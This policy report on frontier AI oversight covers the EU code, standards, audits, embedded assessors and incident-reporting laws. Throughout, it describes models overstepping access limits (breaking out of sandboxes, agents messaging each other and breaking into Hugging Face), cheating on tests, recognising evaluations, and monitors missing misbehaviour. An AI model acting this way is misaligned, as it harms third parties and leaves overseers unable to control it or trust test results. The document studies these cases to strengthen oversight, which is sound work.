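The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The leaders of the safety chapter describe nine months of work and several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

The text became narrower between the first draft, in November 2024, and the final version. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as systemic risks. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is now one of many examples that providers consider when they look for further risks, and automated AI research is one possible source of risk.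 The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter, partly because some were merged. The narrower list makes the assessments more manageable, but giving less prominence to automated research looks like a mistake now that California wants to cap such research.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) adds that xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Anthropic is on the European Commission's list of signatories, but the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not. The number of signatures is a little misleading, because companies that make no model with systemic risk can also sign. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

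Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code creates legal uncertainties and includes measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He has a point about scope, since the chapter asks for things that Article 55 doesn't mention, such as independent outside evaluators and a "healthy risk culture". But the code is optional, and nobody could apply an article that short without adding detail. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta must still comply with Article 55 and, by not signing, gave up the clearest available way to show that it does.

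Signing the code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, although CSET describes the benefit that way. Article 55 lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard provides the presumption, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also states. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. A signatory that follows the code can therefore expect a sympathetic hearing, but it still has to show that it complies.

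### What the late standards did to the AI Act

JTC 21's main task is to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and then the extended deadline of August 2025. An interim review in February 2025 had already found problems with the drafts' level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

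The EU then moved the legal deadlines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the new dates from the agreement of 7 May 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

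Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the postponement as a way to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties apply, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Otherwise, companies would have had to guess how to comply with vague requirements. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave the EU more time.

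The postponement also sets an awkward precedent. If a law waits for a standard, companies that would rather not comply benefit from each month of delay, and some of them may have experts on the committee writing it. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately, and writing these standards is hard enough to explain the delay, but a legislature shouldn't create an incentive to stall. The AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. A better law would require the regulator to publish fallback specifications some months before the deadline, to apply if the committee had not finished.

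The delay did not affect frontier models in the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models already on the market when the duties began. The code made this timetable possible by giving providers something to follow in the meantime.

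The code may have to serve for a long time. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code first. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the first such standard would apply in June 2030.

### Which documents address catastrophic risk

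Many AI standards are about how an organisation runs itself. To meet the best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (published in 2023), a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and improve over time. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The company sets its own objectives and decides which risks are acceptable.

Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025, and its models broke into other organisations' systems the following year. The standard includes no test of whether a model stays in its sandbox, so the break-ins are compatible with the certificate. A well-run management system might help a company learn from such an incident, but buyers would be wrong to treat the certificate as proof that the models are safe.

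The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, and decided that it could not. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk. In ISO's vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A break-in at a hospital is clearly a risk in the second sense, however little it affects the developer's objectives. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also ask companies to assess effects on people and society.)

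JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, the one that took 41 months. The standard gives providers of high-risk systems a clearer route to compliance, with requirements for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It changes very little for the catastrophic risks of frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything".

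In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) found that the framework expects organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk but gives no meaningful guidance on how. CAISI, the NIST centre that tested Anthropic's classifiers, issued two drafts of guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, in July 2024 and January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The drafts directly cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, but developers do not have to follow them.

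The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, is broad and not binding. It covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China also has more exact tests, which concern the content that chatbots produce. A 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee requires providers to test a public chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Regulators use these requirements when they decide whether a chatbot may launch.

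The Chinese tests show that a standard for language models can have numerical pass marks once a government decides what counts as a failure. But the forbidden content is largely political, so a chatbot could pass easily and still be good at hacking into hospital computer systems. China also plans safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which would be more relevant to catastrophic risk if they covered training and internal testing.

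| Document | What it mainly asks for | Does it address catastrophic risk? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | Only if the company includes it | Through contracts, or as evidence in court |
| EN 18286 | A quality management system for high-risk AI | No | Presumption of conformity |
| EU code, safety chapter | Risk assessment, mitigation and reporting | Yes | Accepted way to show compliance |
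| NIST risk framework | A process for managing risk | Only in general terms | Through contracts; its generative AI profile can help a defence in Texas |
| US draft guidance on misuse | Safeguards against specific threats | Yes | None |
| Chinese governance framework | A list of risks and countermeasures | Yes | None by itself |
| Chinese chatbot requirements | Tests of content, with pass marks | Barely | Used in approving public services |

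### Writing a standard before practice has settled

Most of the documents that address catastrophic risk are vague or not binding, mainly for a technical reason. A committee reaches consensus most easily on what its members already do and know to work. Pouget and Zuhdi cite the Commission's specifications for HIV diagnostic tests as an example. These state how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should perform them, what to measure, and what result is good enough. Scientists could agree on those details because they had long experience with such tests and could find out whether each patient was infected.

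Evaluators of frontier models have neither advantage. They can't confirm whether a model that passed a test would have behaved the same way in real use, and their methods change within months. A standard for sandbox tests that took three years to develop, starting in 2023, might well have had no provision for models that suspect they are being tested. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a study in which the Commission's research service rated all eight of the promising AI standards it examined as middling or poor for maturity and detail. They also explain that ordinary software standards don't help much, because engineers can break conventional software into parts and check each one but can't easily do the same with a machine learning system.

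Interim codes are one response to this difficulty. Experts wrote the EU code in nine months because they didn't need a consensus of national bodies, and the Commission can replace it more easily than a harmonised standard. It makes sense for such a code to carry less legal protection, since it has had less scrutiny. But an interim code can become permanent, just as a temporary principle can.

Another option is to revise more often. The leaders of the safety chapter recommended updates about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. That is faster than ISO's five years but still slow for frontier AI. The chapter partly compensates by requiring providers to keep up with the state of the art and to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, even if the code stays the same. This saves the regulator from constant redrafting but leaves companies less sure of what they must do.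 Faster revision would also strain small organisations, though shorter procedures might help consumer and union groups, which already struggle with the length and cost of the existing ones.

The most promising reply is to standardise the evidence and leave the methods to the developer. Aviation has worked this way for decades. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets objectives and the evidence needed for each, with stricter demands where a failure would be worse. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at the strictest level a company must be able to trace every requirement to the code and its tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no matching requirement counts as a fault even if it works. The evidence must also pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

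Developers of AI models can't copy this directly, because no one can trace a model's behaviour to particular requirements. Aviation authorities acknowledge that in machine learning the link between the two is statistical. But a standard can set requirements for statistical evidence. The EU chapter makes a start by requiring evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about real use, and reproducible by others. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The chapter's rules on evaluators' qualifications and budgets could be hard to carry over into a harmonised standard, because the Commission's checklist favours requirements about the product over requirements about a company's competence or resources.

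For unintended access, a standard for evidence could require each developer to submit:

- the list of systems the model was allowed to use, the network settings, and every known difference from real use;
- how the testers chose the tasks, how many runs they did, and a complete record of every run in which the model tried to exceed its limits;
- the 95% upper bound on the rate of unintended access, with and without the barriers in place;
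- separate results for runs in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test;
- a repeat of part of the test by people who had no role in the first one.

Such a standard would still work after someone invented a better sandbox, and a regulator could set a pass mark for it. Committees would also agree on it more easily, because specialists who dispute which safeguard is best can often accept the same description of a fair test.

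Aviation also has a useful rule for deciding when evidence expires. A company that wants to reuse an approved software tool in a new setting must show that the change doesn't matter. A presumption of conformity for a frontier model could work the same way. It would lapse after six months, after any substantial change to the model or its permissions, and immediately after a confirmed break-in. The developer would need new evidence to regain it. In the hospital case, the developer could no longer rely on the test results that the break-in had contradicted.

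## Checking whether a developer complies

A standard for evidence achieves little if only the developer looks at the evidence. But outside verification can mean several kinds of check, and a developer can pass the easiest one while its models remain dangerous.

### What a verifier can ask

A verifier can ask whether the developer followed its plan, whether the plan is adequate, and whether the model is safe. Someone who is good with records can usually find out whether the developer followed its plan. Judging whether the plan is adequate takes a security engineer who knows what could go wrong. Nobody can yet fully establish that a model is safe.

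Suppose a company's plan promises to run every hacking test on isolated machines and to review the network settings each quarter. An auditor samples 40 hacking tests, confirms that all ran on isolated machines, sees four signed reviews, and passes the company. A month later, the company's model breaks into a hospital's server during an ordinary coding task, a kind of work the plan never mentioned. The auditor made no mistake, because the company did everything it had promised. An engineer judging the plan itself would probably have noticed the omission.

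Even whether a developer has complied with its plan can depend on how the plan is interpreted. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of its research. When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that using the model internally did not speed up its research that much. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28 that does not rule out a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. To sign off on the release, an auditor would have had to decide what "expect" meant in a policy the company itself had written.

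### The evidence

A model can score low on a capability evaluation because it held back, or high because it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and it treats its count as a minimum because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some cases. In one hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The run couldn't measure the model's hacking skill, but it was good evidence about whether the model keeps to its limits.

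Safeguard tests measure how well the barriers, classifiers and monitors withstand attack. In July and August 2026, the evaluator METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, and the two found several flaws. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had not verified the repairs. A contract for this kind of test should include a return visit to check them.

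Records cover what happened outside the tests, but there can be far too many for people to read. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Using AI to audit AI may be unavoidable at this volume, but then somebody has to check a sample of the AI's work by hand.

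Interviews with employees can reveal what nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may know that colleagues routinely bypass a control because it slows them down.

A safety case combines all this into one argument that a reviewer can challenge. The closest public example is METR's (2026) review of the argument in an Anthropic risk report about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers used besides the published text: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original and updated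 reviews and explained the differences, so outsiders can see how its view changed.

### A safety case for unintended access

Earlier sections used an illustrative limit of one unintended access in 50,000 tasks. A developer might argue that it meets the limit like this:

1. The model attempts unintended access in at most one task in 500. In 1,500 test runs it made no attempt.
2. The barriers stop at least 99% of attempts. They stopped all 300 attacks in a test.
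3. The barriers are no more likely to fail when the model makes an attempt in real use than they were in the test.
4. The model behaves in real work as it did in the test runs.

Together, the first two figures just meet the limit.

Step 4 is the weakest, because nothing in the first three supports it. The developer chose the test tasks and worded the instructions, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. AISI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially once researchers told the model that anything not listed was off limits. If a developer always includes such a warning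 in its tests, the reassuring result won't apply to customers who leave the warning out.

The model may also recognise the test. If it suspected a test in 96% of the 1,500 runs, and a sceptical reviewer excluded those runs, only 60 would remain. Even if all 60 were clean, the model might still attempt access in up to about one task in 20. With barriers that stop 99% of attempts, unintended access could then occur in up to one task in 2,000, which is 25 times the limit. The reviewer may be too harsh, since a model that suspects a test may behave just as it otherwise would, but we can't tell whether it does from clean runs alone.

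The developer could fix the argument by relying less on the model's good conduct. If monitoring also stopped 99% of escapes before the model reached anyone's system, the pessimistic figure would fall to one in 200,000. But a model that gets past the barriers might also get past the monitor, so the reviewer should next ask for a test that attacks both layers together.

### Models that recognise tests

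AISI tests frontier models before their release, partly to track how easily a monitor could catch each model misbehaving. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI published the findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, and the Chinese news site ifeng relays the 96% figure. In the technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

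The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The model may have dismissed the idea and carried on, so the figure is not the share of runs in which suspicion changed its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know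 both the direction and the size of the effect.

Other companies have the same problem. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, ifeng reports.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if it is more common in tests than in real use. A model that wonders whether it is being tested in 96% of evaluations and 96% of ordinary jobs is suspicious equally often in both. If it wonders this in only 5% of ordinary jobs, the evaluations mostly show how it acts when it thinks someone is checking. A verifier therefore needs records from real use as well as test results.

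A model that suspects it is being tested can also be wrong. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI replicated the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe the situation is simulated.

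A verifier should give bad test results more weight than good ones. If a model breaks out of a test environment, that shows it will break out in at least some circumstances, whatever it believed at the time. Staying inside is weaker evidence, because the model may only have guessed correctly that someone was watching.

### Who has to have an audit

No US law yet requires a developer to let anyone run such checks. Illinois will be the first state with such a requirement. From 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. Developers must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to the National Law Review. The full report is the most valuable part, because developers cannot use trade secrets as a reason to withhold anything from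 the state. But the audit covers only compliance with the framework, so the company whose plan omitted coding tasks would pass.

California has laws about AI auditors but does not require developers to use one. SB 813 lets the state credential "independent verification organisations", which any developer may hire. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards for independence and reporting.

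| Arrangement | Must developers have an audit? | Who may conduct it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | An independent third party | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | An organisation with state credentials | Criteria for credentials due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone on the registry | From 2029 |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Yes | A licensed auditor, perhaps one the state assigns | Needs a new law |
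| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, with duties depending on size | An independent auditor | Before Congress |

Illinois's audit duty starts a year before California's registry, although in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both California laws. If a model broke into a hospital in March 2027, as in the earlier example, none of these laws would yet have required an independent review of the developer.

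SB 813 also gives careful developers more reason to volunteer for an audit than careless ones. A good audit could help a developer in court, but a victim's lawyer could quote a bad one, so a careless developer that expects a bad report is better off without an audit. The state would then learn most about the companies that least need checking, unless insurers or large customers started to insist on audits.

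The November proposal would fix this by making audits compulsory, and the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire them. A surcharge on audit fees would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge is harmless if audits are compulsory, but under SB 813 it would make volunteering for an audit more expensive.

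### What embedded assessors can see and publish

Two companies have let outside assessors work inside their offices while legislators debate. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

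METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A statement that "an independent evaluator" found no serious problem at Anthropic is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the evaluator's tier.

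OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

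| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's, with listed exceptions | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers that OpenAI makes available |
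| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports; interview findings need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the assessor criticise the limits in public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

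Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it may ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report. These terms are quite good for a six-week pilot, with one serious exception. The model that reached the internet in September was an internal research model, and Transluce could not tell the public if it found a similar problem in such a model.

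The rule about Apollo's interviews is also worrying. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignore a safeguard, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it some other way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, which helps, but readers won't know what the claim was. NPR adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might contain that proof. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

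Even so, disclosure terms have improved somewhat since the summer pilot, when OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. All three assessors in the table can now at least explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the larger gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, but the Accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. The four projects cover parts of the harder question of whether the models are safe, but not the simpler question of whether OpenAI does what it committed to, which an ordinary auditor could answer.

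### Secrets and redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has accepted that the company's redactions to METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of progress made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would add to the danger.

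His argument is a reasonable one against publishing the details, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator that can protect them. The public version could then mark each redaction and give its category. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four companies, includes a useful short form of this. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can then rely on METR instead of the companies to judge whether the redactions matter.

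### Depending on the company under audit

Auditors need access to companies' models, and for now that need may threaten their independence more than money does. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given METR access and tokens, which are credits for running their models. An evaluator cannot do its work if a company shuts it out. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

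A company can withdraw access to its models quite easily. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Britain had no power to require the company to submit it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, since only US organisations could use the model at first, and AISI did test the next version.

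The shortage of qualified evaluators makes this worse. METR is one of very few that work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has separated its Anthropic team from the rest of its staff, who can't see the team's work. With more evaluators, each could specialise in one company, and companies would have less reason to withhold information from them. A legal requirement to have an audit would help increase the number of evaluators by giving people a reason to train for the job. But if the requirement takes effect before there are enough qualified evaluators, most audits will be weak.

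Having the state assign auditors has worked elsewhere. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool and whose readings other inspectors sometimes repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The comparison is close for checking network settings and logs, but less so for judging a model's safety, because such a judgement can't be repeated by anyone with the right instrument, as a pollution reading can.

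### Accountants and bank examiners

Financial auditing is a good model for checking whether a company followed its plan. Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, which works tolerably because accountants share detailed rules and can lose their licences, and because public inspectors review their work. The United States added a public inspector in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. The same reasoning supports California's plan to license AI auditors. It also suggests that an organisation such as Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, should not audit OpenAI.

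The comparison with financial auditing fails when the question is whether a model is safe. An accountant can check a payment against a bank statement, but an evaluator has no independent record of how a model would have behaved if it had not detected signs of a test. Even in finance, a clean audit opinion means only that the accounts are fair, and a company with fair accounts can still go bankrupt. Investors mostly understand this, but the public may well not understand that a developer can pass an AI audit and still have an unsafe model.

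Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. It holds for access, since both groups work on the premises and can notice a problem before it harms anyone outside. It fails for authority. A bank can't choose its examiners, and the agency behind them can order it to change. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and its only real sanction is to publish. (It does have an advantage there, because American examiners must keep their ratings of banks confidential.)

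The review teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", while large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. He is right about a full audit, but six people could thoroughly review one narrow subject, such as network isolation. Large teams with legal powers can also fail. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

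### A verification rule for unintended access

A law could combine the examiner's access with an auditor whom the developer doesn't choose:

The regulator assigns a licensed auditor to each frontier developer for three years and pays the auditor from a levy on all frontier developers. The developer may not end the assignment. The auditor may open any system or log that bears on unintended access, question any employee in private, and test the developer's barriers by attacking them without notice. Every six months, the auditor gives the regulator an unredacted report and publishes a version that labels each redaction with its category.

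Unannounced attacks could damage a training run or set off a real emergency response, so one named officer at the developer would need to know about them in advance. The levy should depend on how much computing power a developer uses, so that a small company doesn't pay as much as OpenAI. The three-year term for auditors is a compromise, because a new auditor needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, but one who stays for ten years may come to see the company's habits as normal.

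The auditor should also report separately on whether the company followed its plan, whether the plan was adequate, and how strong the evidence is that the model stays within its limits. For the company whose plan omitted coding tasks, the auditor would have reported that the company followed its plan, that the plan was inadequate, and that the evidence was weak. A single overall grade could have hidden the last two findings behind the first.

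## Reporting incidents and protecting insiders who speak

An auditor who reports every six months may describe a break-in too late for anyone to limit the damage. Legislators therefore also require developers to report incidents to the state, and they protect some employees who speak up when a developer doesn't.

### What incident reports are for

Incident reports help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI proposed a reporting system modelled on those in healthcare and transport, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*. A regulator that receives reports from every developer may notice a pattern that no single company could see.

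Reports can also give early warning. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need to hear about incidents early enough to stop them from becoming catastrophes. And a report can be evidence that a developer broke a rule. California badly needs such evidence because, as the advocacy group ARI points out, it must otherwise rely on press stories, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53.

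It is hard for one incident report to serve as a warning, a lesson for other developers, and evidence the state can use against the company. A warning is most useful within hours, when nobody is sure of the facts, but other developers learn more from a full account that takes weeks to write. A company that expects the state to use a report against it will write as little as possible.

### Definitions and deadlines

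California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
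- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The requirement of death or injury was a late addition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A press release on the California State Senate website had described the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which sounds much broader than the enacted law.

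New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, the same as in Illinois. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

| Law or proposal | What a developer must report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
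|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four events above | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same events | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | When the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and code | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm | When the provider learns that its model was involved |
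| California's November 2026 proposal | More kinds of incident, including loss of control | 48 hours | For the legislature to decide |

California's 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and loss of control normally counts as one only after somebody is hurt. If a model has got into a hospital's network and is about to disable its ventilators, the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone until a patient is injured, unless the model also deceived the developer.

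New York's trigger for the reporting deadline is better than California's. A company in California might argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide whether the event qualifies. Mondaq notes that New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete it in an hour, so the paperwork doesn't justify a 15-day deadline. The form is also too short for other developers to learn much from it.

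### The incidents of 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began in training, when agents running on an unreleased research model found ways to leave each other messages and, by 26 May, to reach the internet. OpenAI had not enabled messaging or internet access for many of these training tasks. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the company resumed its hacking tests after repairs.

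By 8 July the agents were online again, and from 10 to 12 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alarm to the breach the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

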